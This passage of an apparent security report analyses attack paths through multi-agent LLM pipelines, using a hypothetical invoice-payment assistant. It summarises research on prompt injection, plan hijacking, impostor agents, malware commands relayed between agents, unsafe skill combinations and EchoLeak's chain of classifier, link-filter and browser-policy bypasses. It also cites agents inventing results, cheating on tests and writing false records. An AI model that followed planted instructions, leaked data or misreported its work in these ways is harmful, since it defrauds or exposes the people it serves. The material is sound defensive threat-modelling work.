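| Agent substitution | Identity | 131 | 77 |

The class names describe what an attacker might do, but nobody attacked these runs. Some of the errors also fit their class loosely. The example for prompt injection is an agent that claimed to have found something through its search agent when the trace contained no search. The agent invented a result rather than following an instruction from a retrieved page. The pattern for agent substitution appeared in 83.9% of the SWE-bench traces, although each involved only one agent. In those traces, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that the retry had reached the same endpoint.

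All 147 traces had a perfect security score under TRAIL's own rubric. Bappy and colleagues take this as evidence that automated evaluation misses these weaknesses, but the scores could also be perfect because no attack took place in those runs. The traces are better evidence that agents often skip steps and accept unsupported claims, which an attacker could exploit.

### A ten-agent pipeline under attack

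The researchers then built a pipeline in five layers. An orchestrator handed tasks to a planner, which divided them among two researcher agents, an analyst and a coder. A reviewer and a critic examined the results, and a summariser and a validator produced the final answer. The researchers ran the same pipeline with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate across the three models |
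| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The content crossed at least two handoffs and no agent flagged it | 0.61–0.72 |
| Consensus poisoning | The orchestrator accepted a false result without verification | 0.79–0.83 |
| Plan hijacking | Compliance with the plan fell below 0.5 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Agent substitution | Later agents accepted the impostor's output and passed it on | 0.76–0.78 |

Without an attack, the pipeline's accuracy was 0.80. Every attack reduced it, prompt injection the most. Agent substitution reduced it the least, apparently because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the impostors' output. The pipeline rarely recovered from a successful attack. The highest recovery rate was 0.22, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under agent substitution, and no model reached 0.10 under prompt injection or plan hijacking.

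Content from the first two attacks crossed four to six handoffs, whereas other experiments have found that injected text weakens as it passes between stages. Plan hijacking crossed fewer than two on average because it stopped most of the pipeline from running, and a reviewer at the end offers no protection if the attack prevents the review.

The paper calls prompt injection the most effective of the four attacks, although it had the lowest success rate. It reduced accuracy the most, which may be what the researchers meant. The success rates aren't directly comparable, since each attack has its own definition of success and its own starting point. Prompt injection requires control of a page that an agent reads. The other attacks started inside the system, with false verdicts from the reviewer and critic, false signals from the planner, or impostors replacing up to two of three parallel agents.

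The number of runs is also inconsistent. The paper reports 20 tasks and three variants of each attack. With four attacks and three models, that would make 720 runs, but the paper gives 1,080. It also reports 90 runs without an attack, or 30 per model. Both totals would be correct with 30 tasks, so "20" is probably a mistake.

### Does success depend on the architecture or the model?

Bappy and colleagues conclude that attack success depends on the pipeline's architecture and not on the model. Their main evidence is that success rates varied by at most 0.07 between models but by 0.25 between types of attack. However, the rates for prompt injection ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, a difference of 0.11 between models. The paper also states that the gap between prompt injection and plan hijacking is 0.25 for every model, but it is at most 0.14 for the model with a prompt injection rate of 0.72, because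 no model exceeded 0.86 under plan hijacking.

Even with correct figures, the comparison couldn't support a conclusion about the difference between two architectures, because the experiment tested two kinds of attack on only one architecture.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument. It defines the probability of success as

S(G, M, A_k) = Pr[B_k(m, (aᵢ, aⱼ)) = 0]

where G is the pipeline, M is the model and A_k is the attack. B_k equals 1 if message m respects the relevant boundary as it passes from agent aᵢ to agent aⱼ, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability is over messages and handoffs drawn from G. Since M doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the researchers infer that changing the model leaves the success rate unchanged.

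But the model writes the messages. A model that ignores a planted instruction will send a different m from one that follows it, so the probability depends on M even if the formula omits it. The equation assumes what it is supposed to prove. The paper's results also contradict it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently the most robust of the three models and GPT-5-mini the least.

Wang and colleagues' tests of DB-GPT with different models also show that the model matters. Separating the model's effect from that of the agents' arrangement requires varying both. *TAMAS* (2025) does this with ten models, three arrangements and 300 adversarial cases, and found multi-agent systems highly vulnerable overall.

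Bappy and colleagues show that all three models failed often in a pipeline without boundary checks, so switching to another of the three would not have made the pipeline safe. The invoice assistant is more complicated than their formal model, which has no loops or global state.

### Requests from another agent

Models may treat a request differently when it comes from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this with a command that installs malware on the computer running the agent. The command came directly from a user, from hidden text in a retrieved document, or from an agent that had read such a document and asked a second agent to run the command.

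The paper tested 18 models with six versions of the malicious prompt and up to three runs of each. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. This standard is demanding, so the table also counts the model-and-prompt combinations in which the attack succeeded, taken from the paper's detailed results.

| Route | Vulnerable models | Successful combinations, out of 108 |
| --- | --- | --- |
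| User | 17 of 18 | 80 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 63 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 88 (81%) |

The effect was strongest in models that were otherwise cautious. Llama 4 refused all six prompts from a user and all six from a document, but ran the malware for four of six from another agent. Claude Opus 4 ran it for two prompts from a user, one from a document and five from another agent. For less cautious models, the source made little or no difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran the malware for all six prompts from every source.

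An earlier version of the paper tested 17 models with a single malicious command and found 41.2% vulnerable when it came from a user, 52.9% when it came from a document and 82.4% when it came from another agent. Requests from agents succeeded most often in both versions, but the other two routes swapped places. The figures for those two routes evidently depend heavily on the choice of prompts and models.

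Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people. Their experiment can't establish this, because it changed more than the source of the command. The second agent's system prompt told it that other agents would call on it. It also received the command without the urgent and manipulative wording that surrounded it in the other two tests. That wording may have helped models recognise an attack. A fair comparison would give the same model the same text and system prompt and change only the stated sender.

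If the missing wording does explain the result, handoffs are still dangerous, but for a different reason. The first agent removed the warning signs and passed on the harmful part. N5 could do the same by rewriting a pushy, suspicious portal message as a neutral sentence about a new account.

A handoff can also remove the attack. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a tool meant only to check whether a network address responds. All three models passed the malicious command to the tool along with the address when the attack came from a user or a document, but when it came from another agent, they extracted the address and dropped the rest. With a more flexible tool that could start other programs, the attack succeeded even when it came from another agent.

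### Newer models as teammates

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. The closest test of current models is *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* by Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), which covers 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model worked in a small team that included a scripted teammate. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could complete alone, so that a failure would reflect poor teamwork and not a lack of ability.

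In one group of tasks, the scripted teammate repeatedly pressed the model to take an unsafe shortcut. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted in 93% to 98% of tests, while two open-weight models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b, resisted in 56% and 59%. The leading models therefore don't obey a colleague automatically. But the older finding may still hold for newer models, because Lupinacci's second agent received what looked like a routine instruction, not open pressure over several messages.

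In another group of tasks, the leading models took over from a weaker model that had cheated on software tests or written a false record. Their average pass rate was 81%, compared with 97% when the earlier work was sound. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the tasks with bad earlier work, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%.

N7 is in a similar position when it receives N5's report about the new bank account. Nobody is pressing it to break a rule, and it has to find the error in N5's work unprompted. A test of N7 should therefore include plausible false reports from N5 as well as hostile emails, and count how often N7 checks the signed contract.

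## Tracing attack paths through the graph

The worksheets list 24 ways the invoice assistant can fail but don't show which ones a supplier could use to take money. A weakness helps an outside attacker only if text the attacker can influence reaches it and its effects can reach a sink.

An attack path is a route that adversarial content can travel from an entry point to a sink. Developers should also fix flaws that aren't on an attack path, such as the following two. Suppose N8's payment tool crashes when its configuration file contains a typo. Only the company's IT staff can edit that file, so a supplier can't exploit the flaw. Suppose also that N2 writes a sentence explaining each label, and a supplier can make it write nonsense. If the sentence goes to a log that no stage reads, it can't lead to a payment.

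Other weaknesses look minor until the analyst follows them through the graph. When N5 accepts a false statement on the supplier's portal as true, the immediate effect is only a wrong line in a report, but the company loses money several handoffs later.

### Searching from both ends

An analyst can find the attack paths in six steps:

1. Search forward. Start at every entry point and re-entry point, follow the data and control edges, and mark each stage they lead to.
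2. Search backward. Start at every sink, follow the edges in reverse, and mark each stage that leads there.
3. Keep the stages that have both marks, along with the handoffs between them.
4. List the routes through what remains.
5. For each handoff on a route, write down what has to happen for the attack to continue and which checks stand in the way.
6. Test each route in the running system.

The analyst keeps F ∩ B, where F is the set of stages marked in the forward search and B is the set marked in the backward search. Each search looks at every stage and handoff only once, so the first three steps are quick even for a large system. Listing the routes can take much longer because the number of routes can grow far faster than the number of stages.

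For the invoice assistant as a whole, the overlap removes no stages, because an email at N1 can influence all eight and all eight lead to N8. The search is more useful for a narrower question, such as whether the supplier's portal can cause a payment. A forward search from N5 reaches N6, N7 and N8, and also N4 through the reviewer's objections and old notes. N1, N2 and N3 are excluded because nothing from the portal flows back to them. N3 still needs attention, though, because N7's check relies on its contract.

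Many path-listing programs do not visit any stage twice, so they would miss an attack that uses the loop between N7 and N4. The analyst can draw the second pass through the loop as a separate set of stages and limit the number of passes.

### From the supplier's portal to a payment

The false bank account from the previous section can reach N8 through that loop. Suppose the paper supplier sends a genuine invoice for €4,200, and N4 proposes to pay the account on file. Meanwhile, a criminal who has taken over the supplier's portal has posted the false notice there.

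| Handoff | What has to happen | Existing check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portal to N5 | N5 reads the notice as well as the order | None |
| N5 to N7, through shared state | N5 reports the new account as confirmed, without saying that the claim came from the portal | None |
| N7 to N4 | N7 believes the report and objects that the proposal uses an old account | The contract, if N7 compares account numbers |
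| N4 to N7, through N5 and N6 | N4 puts the new account in its next proposal | None |
| N7 to N8 | N7 approves the new proposal | N7 |
| N8 to the bank | The payment tool accepts an account that isn't on file | None |

The attack works only if all six conditions hold in the same run. N7 appears twice, but the analyst shouldn't count it as two checks, because the second proposal contains the change N7 requested and N7 will probably approve it.

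The portal has other routes to N8. A dishonest supplier could inflate an invoice and have its portal confirm the same amount. This attack would need only the handoffs from N5 to N7 and from N7 to N8. Or N6 could save the new account in a note, and N4 could use it months later. These routes depend on different conditions, so blocking one may leave the others open.

To test the first route, the company could set up a copy of the portal with the false notice, connect N8 to the bank's test environment and submit an ordinary invoice. It should repeat the run, since a model may respond differently to the same input, and include control runs without the notice. If no payment goes out, the testers should be able to find where the attack stopped from the logs. They can then insert the false claim by hand at the next stage to see whether the rest of the route works. If the attack fails, the test shows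 only that this notice didn't work, and a criminal could word it differently.

### Causal threat graphs

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a causal threat graph, in which nodes are stages of the agent or states of the system, and an edge means that one compromised node can lead to the next. Each edge lists the attacker's technique and its requirements. The graph also marks where a defence could break the connection. In one of their examples, a hostile web page leads the model to write a harmful tool command, and running the command changes a system file.

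They define the graph as acyclic, so no route returns to an earlier node. For the invoice assistant, the analyst would therefore have to draw N4's first and second plans as separate nodes. This also suits a causal account, because the two plans have different causes.

The survey gives five reference paths as a starting point:

- a user's prompt leads directly to misuse of a tool
- outside content reaches the model and leads to misuse of a tool
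- one tool prepares the conditions for misuse of another
- a poisoned index affects a later query and its answer
- one agent passes an attack to another.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun believe these paths cover most observed exploits but give no count. The route through the portal begins like the second path and then uses the fifth, so an analyst who looked only for exact matches could miss it.

They also propose a measure called privilege-escalation distance:

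PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π

Here U is the set of untrusted inputs, Π is the set of privileged actions, and dist(u, π) is the number of edges on the shortest path from u to π. If the analyst counts handoffs between stages as edges and treats only payments as privileged, the invoice assistant's distance is two, for example from N5 to N7 to N8. Without shared state it would be three, because N5's report would have to pass through N6. If writing to memory also counts as privileged, the distance is one, from N5 to N6.

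According to the survey, a higher value indicates more barriers, but the formula counts a handoff with no check the same as one with a strong check. A new stage between N7 and N8 that only reformatted the payment would raise the distance from two to three without stopping any attack. The measure is better for finding unexpectedly short routes than for comparing the safety of two systems.

### Deriving paths with logic rules

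A program can derive attack paths if the analyst describes the system as a set of facts. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, adapted an existing tool, MulVAL, for this purpose. Security teams have used MulVAL to find multi-step attacks on company networks and cloud systems. It works with facts and rules of the form

L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

which means that L₀ is true if L₁ to Lₙ are all true. For example, if a user owns a file and owners can edit their files, then the user can edit that file. Each conclusion can help satisfy another rule, so a long attack can emerge from short rules.

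ATAG adds facts that record which agents take input from users, which tools each agent has, which agents exchange data, and which communicate with the internet. A fact about an exchange also specifies the channel, which can be short-term memory, long-term memory, or a direct link from one agent's output to another's input. The notation can therefore express N6's notes as well as the main sequence.

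Here is part of the portal route in ATAG's notation, followed by four simplified rules written for this example:

```
externalInteraction(internet, n5, supplierPortal, text).
dataFlow(n5, n7, text, shortTermMemory).
hacl(n7, n8, text, output2Input).
execCode(n8, paymentTool).

exposed(A) :- externalInteraction(internet, A, _, _).
exposed(B) :- exposed(A), dataFlow(A, B, _, _).
exposed(B) :- exposed(A), hacl(A, B, _, _).
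atRisk(T)  :- exposed(A), execCode(A, T).
```

The predicate `hacl` describes direct communication between agents, `dataFlow` describes indirect communication, and an underscore matches anything. The program does the same forward search by deriving from these lines that N5 is exposed, then N7, then N8, and finally that the payment tool is at risk.

The simplified rules assume every handoff passes the attack on. To make the conditions more realistic, Gandhi and colleagues built a database of known LLM vulnerabilities. Each record lists the attack, the model version it worked on, the type of tool and permissions involved, and the attack success rate. If the company changes N7's model, the analyst needs the records for the new one. If there are none, the model may resist known attacks, or nobody may have tested it.

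The researchers applied ATAG to a trip planner and an automatic email responder. They carried out multi-step attacks on both, including some that stole data or misled users, and graphed them. This shows that the notation can describe realistic attacks, but predicting an attack that nobody has tried yet would be a harder test. The logic also yields only true or false, so a rule can establish that N7 might accept a false report but not how often it will.

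### Safe skills that are unsafe together

Text can flow between almost any two parts of an agent, so a search that follows every possible connection finds far too many routes. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for agents' add-on skills in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*. They collected 13,598 skills that had passed security review at ClawHub, a skill marketplace, and looked for combinations that an outsider could exploit.

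In one combination, the first skill reads issues in a GitLab project, and the second installs and runs projects. Each does what its users expect. But anyone can write a public issue, and instructions in an issue led the agent to use the second skill, so a stranger could run code on the agent's computer.

The researchers' tool, KnotScryer, summarises what each skill can receive, produce and affect. It then connects output o of one skill to input i of another only if four conditions hold:

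(o, i) ∈ E_handoff ⇔ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)

- **Compatible:** the second skill can use the type of data that the first produces.
- **Observable:** the agent can see the output. A private log file would not qualify.
- **Controllable:** the agent can supply the input. A login token that the agent doesn't have would not qualify.
- **Evidenced:** the skills' code or documentation supports these claims.

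A connection on this graph isn't necessarily dangerous, so KnotScryer follows the data under four policies, covering data theft, prompt injection, code execution and lasting false information. For data theft, the search starts at a private output and reports a violation if the data reaches a network connection. It abandons a route if something removes the sensitive content or the user explicitly authorises the transfer. The tool then sends a simulated marker along each remaining route, and a language model judges whether a plausible task would connect the skills.

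This process produced 612 chains. The researchers tested all of them on three agent frameworks and three models, allowing up to two attempts each time. On average, 79.2% of the attacks succeeded. The framework made a large difference. With GPT-5.5, the success rate was 51.1% in OpenClaw and 96.9% in OpenCode. OpenClaw routes some skill calls through a gateway and blocks certain network requests, which may explain part of the gap.

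The visibility and control conditions were both important. On a smaller set of 1,062 popular skills, the full method found 13 candidate chains. Without the visibility condition, it found 126, of which the attacks exploited 40.0% on average. Without the control condition, it found 103, and the rate was 33.2%. By comparison, attacks on the same model exploited an average of 85.6% of the 612 chains.

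However, KnotScryer probably misses many unsafe combinations. The researchers also tested a cruder method that matched skills by risk labels. It found 829,462 associations among the popular skills, and in a random sample of 500, between 1.6% and 40.8% were exploitable, depending on the framework. If that sample was representative, even the lowest rate implies about 13,000 exploitable pairs, while KnotScryer found 13 chains. KnotScryer limits how many connections it keeps per output and how many routes it reports per policy, so it omits some by design. Li, Fu and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure how many real chains they missed.

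All the individual skills had passed ClawHub's review, but a Cisco scanner rated every skill safe in only 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). It flagged at least one skill in 522 others, although it couldn't show how the skills worked together. The 84 chains are therefore the strongest evidence that reviewing skills separately can miss a dangerous combination.

One demonstration tested the effect of combining two email skills, one that read an inbox and one that sent messages. A phishing email asked the agent to use the sending skill to send audit information to the attacker, and the agent complied after the user told it to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. The attack failed when the researchers repeated the test without the sending skill. The attacker in this test knew which skills were installed and named the one to use, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

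### AgentLens

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure, from building the graph to testing the routes. Its tool parses an agent's source code and configuration files to find the agent's model interfaces, tools and memory, which become nodes. The calls, data flows and control flows between them become edges.

AgentLens then adds possible weaknesses and the agent's existing defences, such as input checks, permission rules and requests for human approval. It collects the weaknesses from public vulnerability databases and from a scan of the code by Claude Code, which uses ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's list of agent risks.

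The tool searches from each entry point to operations such as running code, changing files or querying a database. It removes routes that lie entirely within longer ones. If several routes share the same entry point, final operation and weaknesses, it keeps one. It ranks the remaining routes by

Priority(p) = 0.7 · V(p) − 0.3 · L(p)

where V(p) is the total severity of the weaknesses on route p and L(p) is its length, both scaled so that the highest value is 1. The formula treats longer routes as harder to exploit. This assumption didn't affect the results, because the researchers tested every route that remained.

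For each route, a language model writes a test input and a realistic conversation of up to five turns to deliver it. The conversation is needed because some operations occur only after earlier steps in a task. AgentLens runs the test with the agent's defences in place and checks for a violation that the researchers defined beforehand. Security experts then review the findings.

The researchers applied AgentLens to five popular open-source coding agents:

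| Agent | Lines of code | Components with possible weaknesses | Routes tested | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aider | 38,246 | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 89,012 | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 106,905 | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 193,577 | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 385,891 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 813,631 | 535 | 70 | 44 |

On average, AgentLens found 14 routes per agent and took about 40 minutes. The 44 confirmed vulnerabilities make up 62.86% of the routes. Twelve of these vulnerabilities have identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and six of those twelve are for code injection.

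The table supports tracing paths rather than counting weaknesses. Goose had nearly ten times as many marked components as Roo-Code but only one more route and two more confirmed vulnerabilities. In MetaGPT, however, each route had exactly one weakness, so reviewing components individually might have found the same flaws, but it wouldn't have shown that an attacker could reach them.

One of Aider's flaws was in the handoff between two models in its "architect" mode, where the first plans a change and the second edits the code. Aider turned off a protective check between them, and instructions in a project's description file could affect the second model's input and the code it wrote.

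Some of the 12 published flaws do not involve an outside attacker. In at least two, the harmful input came from the user's own request. Another exposed a login code on an unencrypted connection and required no planted text. In another case, Aider could fetch an internal network address given in a project file, but the test conversation also asked it to fetch the address, and the user had to confirm. An analyst concerned with hostile documents should count such cases separately.

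Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with two other tools. On Langflow, software for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities. AgentFuzz found three, and Agent Audit, which inspects code without running it, found none that the researchers could confirm. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found three. AgentFuzz had identified 171 chains of calls in Aider that led to 44 dangerous operations, but none of its 30 test messages reached any of those operations. To test a chain, a tool also needs messages that bring the agent to the relevant step.

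AgentLens can confirm a vulnerability by triggering it, but it can't show that it has found them all, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the five agents. To estimate how many it misses, the researchers tested it on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, and it found 15. This 75% rate may be too high for unknown flaws, since the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, could have seen the published ones in training. In three attempts without AgentLens, however, the model found zero, two and two flaws.

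The 26 routes without a confirmed vulnerability aren't necessarily safe, because a route can pass one set of tests and fail another. When the researchers generated new tests for Aider five times from the same graph, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities varied between seven and eight.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. An outsider could make Copilot leak private information by sending an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at the security company Aim found the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was complete in May.

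The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, only to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. The attack then had to get past several components:

| Component | Its job | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection classifier | Block text that tries to instruct the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
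| Retrieval | Find text relevant to the employee's question | One long email covered many topics, so it matched many questions |
| Model | Answer the question | It followed the email and put private data into a web address |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites | It missed an alternative way of writing links and images |
| Browser policy | Load images only from approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list forwarded the request to an outside server |

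The browser loaded the image automatically, so the data leaked as soon as Copilot's answer appeared. Reddy and Gujral's academic case study, *EchoLeak*, likewise attributes the attack to a series of bypasses. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

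Schneider (2026) uses EchoLeak in *Threat modeling agentic AI* to argue against reviewing components separately. In his example, a reviewer applies STRIDE to an assistant's mail intake, retrieval, planner and tools, and finds each acceptable. In Schneider's view, every step works as designed, and the problem appears only when the reviewer follows the email from one component to the next.

Ravia's account doesn't fully support that last point. The link filter was supposed to remove outside links but didn't, and a tester could have discovered this by trying different link formats. The classifier also missed the kind of text it was meant to catch. Fixing the filter alone would have stopped this version of the attack.

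Reviewing each component separately would probably have missed how serious the filter's error was. On its own, the error lets an outside link appear in an answer. It becomes a way to steal data only because the same model reads strangers' emails and private files, and because the browser loads images automatically. The Teams service is an even clearer example. Forwarding a request may be harmless in one product, but it bypassed another product's browser policy, which allowed the whole domain.

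An analyst could have identified the general route in advance. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A forward search from the mailbox and a backward search from any outgoing request would both reach the model. The analyst would then have known to test the link filter and the browser policy, though not that the Teams service would bypass them. This argument relies on hindsight, since nobody has published a comparison of component review and path tracing on Copilot by teams that didn't know about EchoLeak.

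The graph would also have needed to include the browser that displayed Copilot's answer. If it had ended at the text of the answer, it would have contained no outgoing request to trace back from. Logs can have the same gap. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in any records on the customer's computers.

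### Stages of an attack and stages of a pipeline

Security analysts also divide attacks into stages, and these are easy to confuse with the stages of an agent. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use the word promptware for prompts that make an LLM application behave like malware. They describe seven attack stages:

| Attack stage | What the attacker achieves |
| --- | --- |
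| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions forbid |
| Reconnaissance | The hostile prompt finds out which data and tools are available |
| Persistence | The text remains in memory or stored documents |
| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications |
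| Action on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or causes other harm |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. In their short essay *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar invitation that made Google's assistant open Zoom and stream video of the user. That attack included neither reconnaissance nor command and control.

Brodt and colleagues classified 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 crossed four or more attack stages, according to the abstract. The introduction gives the number as at least 15, but the paper's detailed table supports the higher figure. They found that attacks had grown from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five in later years.

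These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so 21 of 36 doesn't mean that most attacks are this elaborate. The classification also counts stages generously in places. It gives EchoLeak four stages, and counts persistence as one of them because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. By that standard, almost any email attack includes persistence.

The number of stages in an attack doesn't measure how many parts of a system the attack passed through. In an October 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and those instructions made it repeatedly fetch new commands from the attacker. Brodt and colleagues count five stages in this attack, all within one application.

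Conversely, the portal attack on the invoice assistant would cross six handoffs between pipeline stages but only two stages of the kill chain. The false notice gives the criminal initial access, and the payment is the action on objective. The attack may need no stages between them, because paying suppliers is the assistant's normal job and doesn't require the model to break a rule.

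## How the count grows with the number of stages

The eight-stage invoice assistant has more weaknesses to check, more combinations of an outside input and a harmful action, more handoffs, and more routes than a single model call. Some of these counts grow by addition and others by multiplication, so whether a longer pipeline multiplies the danger depends partly on what the analyst counts.

### Rows, pairs, handoffs and routes

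If stage i has rᵢ worksheet rows, a graph with n stages has r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ rows, so adding a ninth stage adds only that stage's rows. The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides each stage. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven attack surfaces in one agent's use of a tool: the system prompt, the user's prompt, the list of tools, the agent's choice of tool, the values it passes to that tool, the tool's output and the final response.

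A system with E entry points, including re-entry points, and K sinks has at most E × K pairs of an entry point and a sink. The invoice assistant has four entry points, counting the old notes that N4 reads, and three sinks, so it has at most 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The single call has one entry point, the email, and one sink, the draft reply, so it has one pair.

The number of handoffs depends on how the stages are connected. A chain of n stages has n − 1 handoffs. If every stage can send text to every other, there are n(n − 1) handoffs. For eight stages, the totals are 7 and 56. The invoice assistant falls between these totals because its stages share state. If every stage could read whatever earlier stages wrote, a single forward pass would have 28 possible handoffs, before counting the reviewer's loop and the memory.

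The number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of stages. Suppose a pipeline has five layers with three alternative stages in each, and any stage can pass work to any stage in the next layer. It has 15 stages and 36 handoffs, but 3⁵ = 243 routes. A sixth layer would add three stages and nine handoffs, and triple the number of routes to 729.

Each stage lies on 81 of these 243 routes, so a single weak stage could make 81 routes look dangerous, even though the developers would have to fix it only once. In practice, merging similar routes can leave a small number to test. AgentLens tested an average of 14 per agent after merging.

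### Weighing each item

A count gives equal weight to a public mailbox and a portal that only one supplier can edit. Early work on attack surfaces had this problem. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing) compared versions of a system by counting "attack opportunities", such as open communication channels and permissive access rights.

Manadhata and Wing's attack surface metric gives each item a weight. It covers the methods (pieces of code), channels and data items through which an attacker can send something into the system or get something out. The weight of an item x is

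der(x) = damage potential of x / effort needed to use x

and the measurement consists of three totals:

(Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d))

where m ranges over the methods, c over the channels and d over the data items. Code that runs with administrator privileges gets a higher damage potential than code that runs as an ordinary user. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* builds on the same ratio, adds data about known vulnerabilities and scales the result from 0 to 1.

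For the invoice assistant, the analyst should adjust the metric to score an entry point by the sinks its text can reach. N1 can only extract text, so its own privileges would give it a low damage potential, but that text can influence a payment at N8. Suppose a payment has a damage score of 100 and a reply has 10, while sending an email takes an effort of 1 and taking over a portal takes 10. Dividing damage by effort gives the email and payment pair a weight of 100 and the portal and reply pair a weight of 1, whereas a raw count would treat the two pairs as equal.

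An attacker's effort can be partly measured. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that in a competition to attack an email assistant, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The number of submissions varied enormously between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) scores the damage an agent's tools could do as 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high. Iyer and Babu chose 4 so that one irreversible action scores higher than two reversible ones. The invoice assistant's sinks would score 9, with 4 each for the payment and the outgoing message and 1 for the note. This scale gives a large bank transfer the same weight as a routine reply, so a company would do better to use its own estimates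 of loss.

### Several entry points

Neither counts nor weights give the probability of a successful attack. If an attacker tries k independent entry points, each with a probability p of success, the probability that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has an illustrative 5% chance of succeeding at each entry point, independently of the others, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 18.5% with four entry points and 33.7% with eight. The increase is slightly less than proportional because the attacker gains nothing extra when more than one attempt succeeds.

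The 5% is a round number chosen for the example, but not far from published results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests.

Real entry points are unlikely to be equally weak. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. For unequal entry points, the formula becomes

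P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

Suppose the invoice assistant's four entry points have success rates of 0%, 1%, 3% and 16%. The average is still 5%, and the total is 19.3%. Closing the three best-defended entry points would lower the total only to 16%, while fixing the weakest one would lower it to 4%. The company therefore learns much more from finding out which entry point is weakest than from counting them.

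### Several hops

Adversarial text that takes effect at an entry point still has to reach a sink. Hop survival, s, is the probability that the text remains effective after one more handoff. If s is the same everywhere and the handoffs are independent, a route with h handoffs succeeds with probability s^h.

The table applies this to a payment at N8, using the main sequence of stages and ignoring the shortcuts through shared state. Both survival rates are illustrative. The last row assumes that the attacker uses all four routes and that they succeed or fail independently.

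| Route to the payment | Hops | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From N1, by email | 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| From N3, through vendor documents | 5 | 3% | 33% |
| From N4, through old notes | 4 | 6% | 41% |
| From N5, through the portal | 3 | 13% | 51% |
| At least one of the four | | 21% | 85% |

A longer pipeline protects the company against a stranger who can only send email, but much less against an attacker who controls the portal, because the portal's text enters near the end. When s is 0.8, an attacker who uses all four routes succeeds four times as often as one who only sends an email.

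The 85% assumes that the text has already taken effect at all four entry points, so it isn't the share of attacks that would succeed. If that first step works 5% of the time at each entry point, the four routes have probabilities of 1.0%, 1.6%, 2.0% and 2.6%, and the total falls to 7.1%. An analyst who reports such a total should say where the calculation starts.

Shared state has the opposite effect. If the message history takes text from each entry point directly to N7, every route has two hops. At s = 0.8, each route succeeds 64% of the time, and at least one of the four succeeds 98% of the time. The company still has eight stages, but the attacker has to influence only the last two.

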